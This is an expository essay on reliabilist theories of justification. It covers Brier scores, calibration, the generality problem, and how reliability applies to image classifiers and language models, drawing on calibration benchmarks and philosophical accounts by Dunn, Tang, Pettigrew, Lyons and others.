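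There is some experimental evidence that people's judgements of justification follow their judgements of reliability. Olsson sketches a way to test this. Two groups watch about twenty film clips in which someone forms a belief, for example by looking at a tree in broad daylight. One group judges whether each belief is justified, and the other judges whether it was formed reliably. The groups are separate so that a viewer's answer to one question can't influence her answer to the other. If the groups largely agree, that supports reliabilism as an account of the everyday concept of justification. If answers about justification agree with one another but answers about reliability are scattered, that counts against it. On Olsson's reading, the critics Earl Conee and Richard Feldman predict scattered answers about reliability, because people have no basis in an ordinary case for classifying the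 process that formed the belief.

Jönsson's (2013) *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* reports three experiments on these questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had arrived at their beliefs. The viewers tended to choose the same verbs, although the wording of the task didn't suggest any. In the third experiment, he found a very strong correlation between how reliable people judged the belief-forming processes to be and whether they judged the resulting beliefs to be justified.

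This is good evidence that people connect justification with reliability, and it counts against the prediction that their judgements would be scattered. It is weaker evidence that justification comes in degrees, because the share of people who call a belief justified would also rise smoothly with reliability if each person applied a strict threshold but different people set it at different levels. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would have to ask each person for a graded rating and see whether it keeps rising among processes that person already considers reliable enough. Jönsson also found the same strong correlation for judgements about knowledge, so anyone who takes his result to show that justification is graded would have to conclude that knowledge is graded too, which most philosophers reject.

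### What a yes-or-no standard is for

At some point Jones has to stop testing the widget and either pass or reject it, and a degree of justification does not determine which she should do. Several other things people do with beliefs are also yes-or-no.

Assertion is one practice that may need a threshold. Someone who says flatly that a widget is sound gives her listener a claim he can rely on and repeat without a probability. She could say "very probably sound" instead, but a listener who had to keep track of a probability for everything he was told would soon have more than he could combine. Adler calls the move from a probability to an unqualified judgement "detachment". He objects to Smith that no probability based only on the rate of defects permits this move, however high it is. So even if assertion needs a threshold, it may not be a threshold for the truth-ratio alone.

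Accepting a claim also closes an inquiry. If a friend tells you that Jim will be in Tallahassee next Monday, and you accept it, you can book a table without first working out the chance that Jim, who is young and healthy, will have a heart attack. Adler argues that your background knowledge had already ruled this out when you accepted the claim, and that raising the heart attack as an open possibility afterwards takes back your acceptance. New evidence, such as news that Jim is in hospital, would reopen the question. Someone who worked only with degrees of belief would need a separate rule for when to stop inquiring.

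People also need a yes-or-no standard to hold one another responsible. If a defective widget reaches a customer, the manager will want to know whether the worker who passed it was entitled to do so. It helps if the factory has set a standard in advance, and it then matters much less that the figure is arbitrary. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is useful even though driving at 31 is hardly different. But Smith would meet any standard based only on his share of correct stamps, and the manager still holds him responsible for not doing the test and threatens his job.

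The threshold need not be the same for all these uses or in every situation. A worker may be entitled to tell a colleague that a widget is probably fine before she is entitled to stamp it, and a factory that supplies aircraft makers may require a second test where a toy factory would not. A graded theorist can therefore accept thresholds for asserting, ending an inquiry and assigning blame, let them vary with the stakes, and still deny that any of them is where a belief becomes justified.

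## Reliability for degrees of confidence

Claims such as "the widget is sound" and "the bird is a heron" are either true or false, but people often have only intermediate confidence in them, and many learned systems attach a number to each answer. A reliabilist then has to explain what makes a credence of 0.6 reliable.

The truth-ratio cannot measure the reliability of credences, because a credence of 0.6 in rain is neither true nor false. Tang shows in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016) that it doesn't help to count a credence as correct whenever the claim it concerns is true. Suppose a woman knows that it rains on 90% of days in her city, yet has a credence of only 0.51 in rain for each day of the coming month. If it rains every day, all her credences count as correct even though each should have been much higher, because this method ignores the number it is meant to assess.

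### The Brier score and calibration

A better measure uses each credence's distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A credence of 0.6 in rain is 0.4 away if it rains and 0.6 away if it doesn't. But averaging these distances rewards exaggeration, as Dunn explains in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015). Suppose the image reader gives 0.923, its truth-ratio, as its confidence in every label. Its average distance from the truth is about 0.142. If it gave 1 every time, the average would fall to 0.077.

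Squaring the distances removes this reward. Glenn Brier proposed the squared measure in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If a source gives *N* answers, *c*ᵢ is its confidence in answer *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Claiming certainty every time now scores 0.077, and giving 0.923 every time scores 0.071. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects her best score from reporting 0.7, and the same holds for any other credence. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

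Calibration compares confidence with frequency. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days for which she gives a 20% chance, on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance, and so on for every figure she uses. To measure how far a source falls short of this, we sort its answers into groups that have the same stated confidence. If group *j* contains *n*ⱼ answers, all given with confidence *b*ⱼ, and a share *r*ⱼ of them are right, then:

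Calibration score = Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*)(*r*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)²

The Brier score is this quantity plus another, called refinement:

Refinement score = Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) *r*ⱼ(1 − *r*ⱼ)

Refinement ranges from 0, the best value, when every group is entirely right or entirely wrong, to 0.25, the worst, when every group is half right. A source can improve its refinement by being right more often or by better separating the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong, which is called discrimination.

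### Three versions of the image reader

The image reader could assign the same labels but set its confidence by different rules. A uniform version gives a confidence of 0.923 for every image. A sorting version gives 0.97 for common images and 0.50 for rare ones. An overconfident version gives 0.97 for every image.

| Version | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
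| Uniform | 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Overconfident | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

All three versions have a truth-ratio of 92.3%. The uniform version is calibrated over the whole test set, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which labels to doubt. The sorting version is also calibrated, and it discriminates between right and wrong labels, with an average confidence of 0.94 in the right ones and 0.66 in the wrong ones. But it discriminates imperfectly, because it gives the 27 wrong labels on common images the same 0.97 confidence as the 873 right ones.

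The overconfident version's figure is correct for common images but 47 percentage points too high for rare ones. Its Brier score is only 0.002 worse than the uniform version's, because rare images make up just a tenth of the test set. (Whether a source should also be calibrated within each kind of case is a separate question.)

Engineers can often correct overconfidence after training. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods, including temperature scaling and histogram binning. Such a method could turn the overconfident version of the image reader into the uniform one by replacing 0.97 with 0.923. But a method that uses only the stated confidence could not turn it into the sorting version, because the overconfident version gives the same number to common and rare images.

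### Calibration as reliability

Dunn argues that the reliability of a process is its calibration alone. In his example, someone notices a blue patch in a tree and forms a credence of 0.95 that a blue jay is there, and 95% of such patches are blue jays. When she notices a red patch, she forms a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there, and 70% of such patches are cardinals, since some are berries. Both credences seem fully justified. If she instead responded to blue patches with a credence of only 0.6, that credence would be much too low, yet its Brier score would be 0.17, better than the 0.21 for her sensible credence about cardinals.

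The Brier score gives this result because it penalises any process that produces middling credences, even when the evidence calls for them. Lower scores are better, and a process that always gives 0.6 averages 0.24 when 60% of the claims are true, while one that always gives 0.9 averages 0.09 when 90% are true. The credences of 0.95 and 0.7 both have perfect calibration scores, but the overcautious 0.6 does not.

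A defender of the Brier score could reply that reliabilists already accept that people in bad circumstances may have few justified beliefs, and that red patches are bad evidence. Dunn answers that this reply overlooks a difference between beliefs and credences. Someone with weak evidence can only believe or not believe, but someone with a credence can lower it to fit the evidence. Once she has done so, she could not have formed a better credence from the red patch.

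He also explains why reliabilists didn't have to choose between the two measures when they discussed only plain beliefs. If we treat a belief as a credence of 1, its calibration score is (*r* − 1)², where *r* is the truth-ratio. A higher truth-ratio then always means better calibration as well as more truths.

A process can be calibrated by luck, so Dunn counts the credences it would produce in nearby possible situations as well as those it actually produces. He imagines a professor who alternately lies and tells the truth to the students who ask him questions. Jane has always happened to get the truth, but she could easily have arrived one place earlier in the queue and been told a lie. To assess a process, we should therefore vary accidents, such as when Jane arrives, and hold fixed stable patterns, such as the professor's habit of lying to every other student. Dunn admits that this distinction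 is vague.

Goldman considered a calibration account in 1986 and rejected it. He imagined a person with many opinions, 70% of them true. She can make herself perfectly calibrated by giving each opinion a credence of 0.7, without any insight into which are true. Dunn replies that the 70% figure is probably an accident. As she forms new opinions and drops old ones, the share of true ones will change, and a credence of 0.7 will no longer match it.

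This reply fails if the share is stable. Suppose someone considers a claim only when she also considers its negation, and gives each a credence of 0.5. Exactly half of the claims she considers must be true, so she is perfectly calibrated in every possible situation. Dunn accepts that she is perfectly reliable and compares her to someone who believes only things like "Either a tiger is running towards me or it isn't". Such a person has a serious problem when there is a tiger, but her beliefs are still reliable.

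Dunn treats a medical example in the same way. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a broken finger. One method of diagnosis assigns every patient a credence of 0.7 in a break. A second method also uses the severity of pain. It assigns 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a break, and 0.5 to the 50 in mild pain, 25 of whom do. If these proportions are stable, both methods are perfectly calibrated. A doctor would still prefer the second, which has a better refinement score (0.17, compared with 0.21 for the first). Dunn concludes that the second method is more informative but not more reliable.

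On this account, how reliable the uniform image reader is depends on whether the proportion of rare images, one in ten, is stable where people use it. If half of the images could easily have been rare, the reader would then be right only 73.5% of the time while still giving a confidence of 0.923, whereas the sorting version would remain calibrated. If the proportion is stable, the two versions are equally reliable. That is an odd thing to tell a user who has a rare image, and it is acceptable only if reliability is one virtue among several.

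### Matching the evidence

Tang argues that even stable calibration is not enough for justification. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in her city can be well calibrated by giving a 20% chance of rain every day, without considering the latest weather data. But if she ignores strong new evidence of rain on Wednesday, her credence of 0.2 for that day is no longer justified. Dunn's account of reliability can survive this objection because he leaves open whether justification also requires other virtues. A reliabilist who says that calibration is all there is to justification cannot give that reply.

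The Brier score does penalise the forecaster for ignoring the data, but Tang shares Dunn's objection to it. Someone who sees only the silhouette of what may be a horse should have a middling credence that it is one, and that credence needs no improvement. A defender of the Brier score could count a process as perfect if no available process scores better. If "available" means possible in principle, a process that is always certain and right is available, and almost nobody is perfectly justified. If it means within the person's abilities, someone who cannot follow a simple inference is perfectly justified in a credence that ignores it.

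Another proposal is that a credence should match the objective probability of the claim itself. Tang objects with the case of Jack, who 60% of the time asserts something he knows to be true and 40% of the time asserts something he knows to be false. Each claim may already have an objective probability of 1 or 0, but 0.6 is the right credence for someone whose only evidence is that Jack asserted it.

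The moral he draws is that reliability has to be tied to the evidence, or ground, from which a credence comes. On his account, a credence is justified if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It rests on some ground, such as an experience or a memory, and the objective probability that the claim is true, given that ground, equals the credence or is close to it.
2. The person has no more inclusive ground on which that probability would be clearly different.

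A person who seems to see an elephant may satisfy the first condition with a high credence that one is there. If she also remembers taking a drug that makes people hallucinate elephants, she fails the second. He uses "objective probability" to mean how often such claims would be true over many similar cases, including hypothetical ones, so a credence of 0.5 in heads can be justified even for a coin that someone tosses only once. He acknowledges that the result depends on which cases count as similar.

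The second condition covers only evidence that the person has. If the forecaster never opens the weather data, she has no more inclusive ground, and her credence of 0.2 meets the condition. We can criticise her for not looking, but that is a criticism of her inquiry rather than her credence. Similarly, the image reader and its user have different evidence. The uniform version of the reader receives the whole image, which may contain enough to show that it is of a rare kind, so its confidence of 0.923 does not reflect all the evidence it has. A user who sees only the label and the number, and can't tell common images from rare ones, may be justified in a credence of 0.923.

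### Pettigrew's account

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *What is justified credence?* that Dunn's and Tang's accounts are extensionally equivalent once repaired, meaning that exactly the same credences are justified on both. Pettigrew borrows Comesaña's idea of identifying a process by the ground on which it works. For example, one process gives a credence of 0.7 to "There is a cardinal" when someone sees a red patch. Because it produces only that credence, it is calibrated if a cardinal is present in about 70% of the nearby cases in which the person sees such a patch. That share is more or less what Tang means by the objective probability of a cardinal given the red patch, so Dunn's condition on the credence is the same as Tang's first condition.

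The equivalence depends on the repairs, one of which changes Tang's second condition. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a credence of 0.5 that a die has landed on an even number, and both base it only on knowing that the die is fair. A friend who has seen the die tells Ann that the number is 2 or 3. He tells Ben that the number is less than 4, and then that it is greater than 1. Ann and Ben now have the same total information, and 0.5 is the right credence given that information. But Ben also has the partial ground that the number is less than 4, and given that alone, the probability of an even number is one third. Tang's second condition therefore rules out Ben's credence but not Ann's.

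Pettigrew responds by distinguishing two kinds of justification: a credence can fit the ground on which it actually rests, or it can fit the person's total evidence. The forecaster's 0.2 is justified only in the first sense. This treats Ann and Ben alike, but it partly relabels the original objection. In an earlier blog version of *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew described someone who draws a white ball numbered 73 from an urn in which half the balls are white. She looks at its colour but bases her credence that it is white only on the number, so she sets it at 0.5. The blog version treats her credence as unjustified, while the 2018 paper counts it as justified relative to its ground. Anyone who thinks she is ignoring what she can see will care mainly about whether her credence fits her total evidence.

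Pettigrew also thinks that Dunn and Tang don't explain why it is valuable for a credence to match the objective probability rather than some other quantity, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who believe the claim. He answers that accuracy is what matters, meaning high credence in truths and low credence in falsehoods. On his account, a credence is justified if, given the ground it rests on, no other credence in the same claim has a clearly higher expected accuracy.

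The Brier score shows why this leads to the same verdicts. If the objective probability of a claim, given the ground, is *p*, a credence of *x* in it has this expected score:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the evidence, so changing the credence doesn't affect it. The term (*x* − *p*)² is smallest when *x* equals *p*. For the red patch, the unavoidable part is 0.21, and a credence of 0.7 adds nothing. For the blue patch, the unavoidable part is only 0.0475, but a credence of 0.6 adds 0.1225. Brier scores therefore mislead when we compare credences that rest on different evidence, but they identify the right credence for any given evidence. This answers the objection about middling credences and gives "available" a sensible meaning, since the only alternatives are other credences based on the same ground.

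All three accounts rely on objective probabilities that people seldom know. Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, therefore asks which method a person should use to estimate them. He proposes comparing methods across a set of ways the world might be, and choosing the one with either the smallest worst-case error or the smallest weighted average error. A person can do this without knowing the true probabilities, but her credence is then justified only relative to the methods she compared, the possibilities she considered and the way she measured error. Someone else could reasonably have made different choices.

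### How well language models are calibrated

Researchers often ask language models to state their confidence in each answer, because companies often give no access to the probabilities that their models compute internally. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) cites Guo and colleagues (2017) as early evidence that deep neural networks are often poorly calibrated. It reports a test of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

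That average combines errors in opposite directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. Michael and colleagues also varied the difficulty of a single task. They asked the models to guess the age at death of a person of a given sex and minimum age, and to say how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%.

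People show the same pattern, which can arise without vanity. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The uniform image reader is an extreme case, because its confidence is 0.923 for every image, which is too low for common images and far too high for rare ones. On the life-expectancy task, Michael and colleagues also found that expected calibration error was 0.037 for models marketed as reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. This measure sorts answers into bands of confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

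ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models three times each on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models in the test. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

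ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe these scores as measures of calibration, but Brier scores also depend on refinement. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet scores 0.1875, which is worse than ten of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so its good score owes something to discrimination. Its right answers were more common the higher its stated confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the diagnosis of poor calibration is secure, because refinement can contribute at most 0.25. At least 0.117 of its score must come from miscalibration, as much as if its confidence were 34 percentage points off on every answer.

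Calibration also varies widely among other recent models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks involving proofs, and errors above 0.4 for several older models.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models' answers when the evidence is easy to find and when it is buried. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer. In the easier condition it gave 123 such answers, with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in a small sample. With buried evidence the figures were 98.4% and 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident with buried evidence, and it spread its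 answers over more levels of confidence. Subtracting 16 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence would bring it close to calibration on questions like these, but it would then resemble the uniform image reader, with nearly the same confidence in its right and wrong answers.

These figures apply to particular models and questions, and to the models' stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated confidence may partly reflect how a prompt asks for it. A user who wants to rely on a model's stated confidence needs results for that model on her own kind of task.

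### What a graded score leaves undecided

Calibration and the Brier score can rank two sources differently. Dunn imagines two burglar alarms. One responds to a sound with a credence of 0.6 that there is a burglar, and is right 60% of the time. The other responds to a shadow with a credence of 0.96, and is right 95% of the time. The sound alarm is slightly better calibrated, but the shadow alarm has the better Brier score, 0.048 against 0.24. Anyone would rather install the shadow alarm, unless it missed many more burglars. Dunn can agree and still call the sound alarm more reliable, so someone choosing between sources needs to know more than which is more reliable in his sense.

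A graded score also leaves open how close a credence must be to the right probability. Tang allows that a difference of 0.1 might be acceptable in one context but only 0.01 in another. We therefore still have to decide where to put a threshold, this time for the permitted difference instead of the truth-ratio.

Scoring credences helps with Adler's factory, where Smith passes every widget unseen and still has a better record than Jones, who tests each one. Suppose each of them gives a credence that a widget is sound instead of a plain verdict. Smith's is always 0.999. Jones's is 0.999997 when the detector reads "OK" and about 0.75 when it reads "Defect". Both are calibrated, but Jones now has the better Brier score, about 0.00075 to Smith's 0.0010. The score doesn't settle Adler's main complaint, which was about Smith's outright acceptance and not his credence.

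Pettigrew derives a rule for outright belief from the same concern with accuracy. Let a true belief have value *R*, a false belief have value −*W*, and suspending judgment have value 0. If a claim has probability *p*, believing it has higher expected value than suspending judgment when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W*/(*R* + *W*). Someone who thinks a false belief is nine times as bad as a true belief is good should therefore believe only what is more than 90% probable. This gives the reliability threshold a rationale it lacked when philosophers simply called it high. But neither calibration nor the Brier score determines the ratio of *W* to *R*. The rule also doesn't distinguish Smith from Jones, since 0.999 passes any lower threshold.

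## Which cases count when a system is right on some inputs and wrong on others

The image reader meets a 90% reliability threshold on its whole test set (92.3% correct) but not on rare images (50% correct). Suppose it labels a rare image "bittern", and a user who sees only the label correctly believes that the bird is a bittern. Process reliabilists have to decide which of the two figures determines whether her belief is justified.

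### One act, many process types

Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) is its best-known statement. In their example, a woman looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no truth-ratio. Only a type of process can be right 80% or 90% of the time, and the chain belongs to indefinitely many types. The woman formed her belief by sight, by judging a tree from its leaves, and by identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. Sight is fairly reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions generally isn't.

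The user who accepts "bittern" also does several things at once:

| Process type | Truth-ratio | Above 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a label from the image reader | 92.3% | Yes |
| Accepting a label for a rare image | 50% | No |
| Accepting the label for this one photograph | 100% | Yes |

The narrowest type is no use, because it would make every true belief justified and every false one unjustified. Very broad types give the same standing to beliefs that plainly differ in quality. Conee and Feldman point out that we can be well justified in believing at a glance that there is a tree in the yard, but not that it has a particular number of leaves.

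Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a rule that selects the type of process whose reliability counts. The rule must be principled, so that nobody can choose types case by case to get the verdicts they want. Its verdicts must be defensible, and it must not rely on a disguised judgement about justification. A theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might sort beliefs well, but reliability would play no part in the sorting. Without such a rule, they argue, reliabilism resembles the claim that the "suitable type" of horse wins races, which is empty until someone explains what makes a horse suitable. They thought the prospects of finding a rule were "worse than bleak".

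### Everyday classes

One suggestion is to use the classes that people ordinarily use. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argues that people converge on these far more than the critics expect. He draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on naming objects, which found that someone who sees a kitchen chair will usually call it a chair rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in one of her studies at least 530 of 540 answers used the middle-level word. Olsson's explanation is that people balance the effort saved by broad categories against the information gained from narrow ones. "Furniture" conveys almost nothing about a thing's shape or use, "chair" conveys that it has a seat and legs, and "kitchen chair" adds little more.

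Olsson expects the same of events, including the forming of beliefs. We would sooner describe a child as walking to school than as crossing the street or getting an education, and we would describe the woman at the window as seeing a tree. In Jönsson's experiments, people who watched film clips tended to choose the same verbs, which supports Olsson's view.

By this standard, the user of the image reader "got it from the program". Her belief then comes from a process with a truth-ratio of 92.3% and is justified, even though the photograph is of a rare kind. But people may agree on this description only because they know so little about the case. If they learned that the program is wrong about half of all rare images, many would presumably describe what she did more narrowly. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, adds that a theory of how people judge justification need not show which beliefs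 are justified. Olsson can reply that he wants to clarify the everyday concept, which he thinks can tolerate some imprecision. That is a reasonable aim, but a user who wants to know whether to believe a particular label needs more than the usual description.

### Classes based on evidence

On Comesaña's account, the relevant process type is believing a certain claim on the basis of certain evidence. The user's evidence is that the reader returned "bittern", so we should ask how often that label is right. Suppose the reader returned "heron" for 100 test images and was right about 96 of them, and returned "bittern" for 20 and was right about 9. A user would then be justified in believing the label "heron" but not the label "bittern".

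This classification divides beliefs exactly as finely as the user's evidence does. The reader may do well with bitterns by day and badly at dusk, but if she sees only the label, all her bittern beliefs belong to one type. If she could also see the photograph, her evidence might be so detailed that nobody would ever have it again, and her belief would once more be the only member of its type. *Solving the Current Generality Problem* agrees with Comesaña that the reasons for a belief are what matter, but objects that his types are too specific.

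Lyons objects instead that Comesaña's types leave out how the mind gets from the evidence to the belief. One user might accept "bittern" after weighing what she knows about the reader, while another accepts anything that appears on a screen. If the label is the only evidence that counts for both, their beliefs belong to the same type, even though the second user's habit would mislead him almost anywhere else.

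### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons therefore classifies processes by how the mind carries them out. An algorithm, in his sense, is a step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Someone who finds 7 times 8 by recalling a table uses a different algorithm from someone who adds 7 eight times. A parameter is a psychological variable that affects processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, mood, or the contrast in the image that reaches the eye. Two acts of belief formation belong to the same type if and only if they use the same algorithm with the same parameter values.

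Seeing something in poor light thus usually involves a different process from seeing it in daylight, but looking on a Wednesday involves the same process as looking on a Thursday. A change of subject matter does not automatically change the process either. To stop people from counting every input as a separate algorithm, Lyons asks whether the underlying mechanism could do one job without the other. If no injury could destroy a person's ability to recognise dogs while leaving her ability to recognise cats intact, she uses one algorithm for both.

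Lyons imagines someone who identifies all birds by a single algorithm and, without knowing it, is much better with some species than with others. According to the theory, if no parameter accounts for the difference, her beliefs about all the species are equally justified. If the algorithm is good overall, even her beliefs about species she always gets wrong are justified.

Lyons supports this verdict with the case of someone who "multiplies" by adding. Asked for 2 times 2, this person adds 2 and 2 and correctly answers 4. The method works for no other pair of positive whole numbers. It gives 5 for 2 times 3 and 6 for 3 times 3. Surely the person is not justified in believing that 2 times 2 is 4 just because the method happens to succeed there. Lyons concludes that we should not separate a bad process's successes, or a good process's failures, from the rest of its results.

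On this view, a user who accepts every label in the same way uses one process for common and rare images, so the reliability figure is 92.3% for both. Looking inside the machine would not obviously separate the two cases, because the machine also performs the same steps on every image.

The comparison with multiplication is not entirely fair to the birdwatcher, though. Adding gives the right answer for 2 times 2 by coincidence, whereas she may be good with ducks because she has spent years beside a lake. Lyons allows for some such differences. If she checks seven features before she calls a bird a blue jay but only two before she calls one a crow, the number of features is a parameter, so her beliefs about the two species can differ in justification. He expects many lasting differences in reliability to have this kind of cause. But a learned system's reliability usually differs between cases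 because of its training, for example because its makers supplied more pictures of one kind than another. That difference in training doesn't affect what happens in the mind of a user who sees only the label.

### Dividing by statistics

James Beebe proposed in 2004 that statistics should decide how finely to divide a process. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, go through his proposal in detail. All members of a type must solve the same kind of problem, by the same algorithm, with the same basic mental capacities. Those conditions still admit absurd types, such as seeing by middle-aged men on Wednesdays, so Beebe adds a test. A feature *F* is statistically relevant to a type *T* if

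P(true belief | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | *T*)

We divide a broad type, such as sight, by every relevant feature until no relevant division remains. A belief's type is the resulting class that contains it. Light and distance are relevant to sight because they affect how often it is right, but the day of the week presumably is not.

For the image reader, this procedure gives a promising first result: whether an image is rare is plainly relevant, so the user's belief belongs with the rare images and is unjustified. But Dutant and Olsson prove that the procedure must also divide every type that contains both true and false beliefs. Take any such type *T*, and let *T*+ be the part of it that contains only the true beliefs. The truth-ratio of *T*+ is 100% and that of *T* is lower, so belonging to *T*+ is a relevant feature, and we have to divide *T*. Among the rare images, for example, the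 procedure would separate the 50 right labels from the 50 wrong ones. Either it never reaches a final type, or it reaches one whose truth-ratio is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false. So if the procedure gives a definite answer, it makes every true belief justified, including those that come from wishful thinking.

Dutant and Olsson try several repairs. One is to ignore any division that does not move the truth-ratio across the reliability threshold. This fails because *T*+, which contains only the true beliefs, always lies above the threshold, and its counterpart, which contains only the false ones, always lies below it, so one of the two still divides any mixed type. Another is to require a division to change the truth-ratio by some minimum. This fails for any minimum below 50 percentage points, because the truth-ratio of every mixed type is at least 50 points from either 100%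 or 0%.

A third repair, taken from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, excludes divisions that refer to the outcome itself. This blocks the proof, because *T*+ can't be defined without mentioning truth. But suppose a man calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is usually wrong, except where maples grow. The category "near maples" doesn't refer to truth, and it raises his truth-ratio, so his belief counts as reliably formed whenever he stands among maples. The rule now measures how likely he is to be right in his present surroundings, and even a very poor method can score well on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a later version of Beebe's solution, by Kampa (2018), meant to answer these objections.

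### The case for measuring reliability locally

All these proposals are attempts to find the right process type. We could instead keep the type broad and narrow the range of evaluation, the set of cases over which we measure its reliability. The two approaches are easy to confuse because "accepting labels for rare images" and "accepting labels, measured over rare images" have the same truth-ratio of 50%. But narrowing the type requires some difference in how the belief was formed, whereas narrowing the range requires only a reason to count some cases and not others.

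Learned systems provide an argument for the narrower range:

1. People can form justified beliefs by accepting what a learned system tells them.
2. Over all possible inputs, almost every such system is unreliable.
3. No acceptable way of making the process type finer removes the difficulty.
4. If reliabilism is true, we must therefore measure reliability over some smaller set of inputs.

Learned systems often do better than people within a limited field, which supports the first premise. Models that predict house prices, for instance, can outperform human judges on the types of house in their training data but do worse on other types. Someone who thinks a user also needs evidence of the system's reliability could reject the premise as it stands. But reliabilists have always allowed that people can be justified without such evidence, so most of them should accept the premise.

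The second premise is fairly trivially true if "all possible inputs" includes every arrangement of pixels, since most arrangements look like static. But classifiers also fail on realistic images. Alcorn and colleagues reported in 2019 that an image classifier was perfect on vehicles in ordinary positions but wrong on 97% of their possible poses. It labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Conditions can also change after a system is trained. When the pandemic began, programs that had learned to treat sudden purchases of garden equipment as a sign of fraud encountered many that were legitimate.

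The case of a user who has only the label supports the third premise. Her evidence, the everyday description of what she does, and her mental steps are the same whether or not the system is in difficulty. Comesaña's types distinguish one label from another, but they group an ordinary view of a scooter with a strange one that gets the same label. Beebe's types separate these two views, but they keep dividing cases until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones.

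The conclusion does not follow directly from the second premise. Few reliabilists meant to count static among the relevant cases. Conee and Feldman use William Alston's definition, which says a process is reliable if it would produce mostly true beliefs in a broad variety of typical situations. Overturned buses are not typical, so a system that fails on them might still be reliable in Alston's sense.

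Differences in accuracy between groups of people are a better reason for going beyond typical cases. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that classified faces by gender. Accuracy was around 99% for lighter-skinned men and as low as 65.3% for darker-skinned women, where guessing would give about 50%. All these faces are typical inputs, so a figure for typical inputs would be an average that describes neither group. If we measure reliability locally, within each group, a user can be justified in accepting the program's answer for a lighter-skinned man but not for a darker-skinned woman.

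These older results do not describe the systems in use now, but performance is still uneven. Michael and colleagues tested language models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they were right much less often on logic puzzles than on average. A user can tell that she is asking about a logic puzzle, but she may not know that a face or a photograph belongs to a group on which a system does badly.

### Similar contents and similar inputs

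A defender of local measurement has to say which cases are local. Choosing the cases by whether the system gets them right would repeat Beebe's mistake, so the choice must not depend on success. One proposal uses two restrictions and adds a condition about luck:

- The cases must have similar contents. For a belief that a picture shows a hammer, we count the pictures that the system labels "hammer" and those that it should have labelled "hammer".
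- The inputs must be similar to the actual one, in the sense that plausible changes could turn one into the other. A face in slightly different light counts, and a face with a third eye does not.
- The system's success over these cases must be no accident. It might result from training on cases of the same kind, for example.

The restriction on contents is there because accuracy varies with the label. Wong and colleagues found that image classifiers recognised teapots, cats and hammers well but screens and printers poorly. Counting the hammers a system missed, as well as those it wrongly reported, prevents it from looking good merely because it seldom answers "hammer".

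Judging whether inputs are similar requires a measure of distance. For data such as loan applications, we can add up the differences in age, income and other features, after dividing each by how much that feature usually varies so that large sums of money don't outweigh everything else. Distance between images is harder to measure. Moving the camera a little to the left may change almost every pixel although the picture looks the same, whereas altering one well-chosen pixel can change a classifier's answer. A useful measure therefore has to reflect which changes matter, and that can't be determined from the pixels alone.

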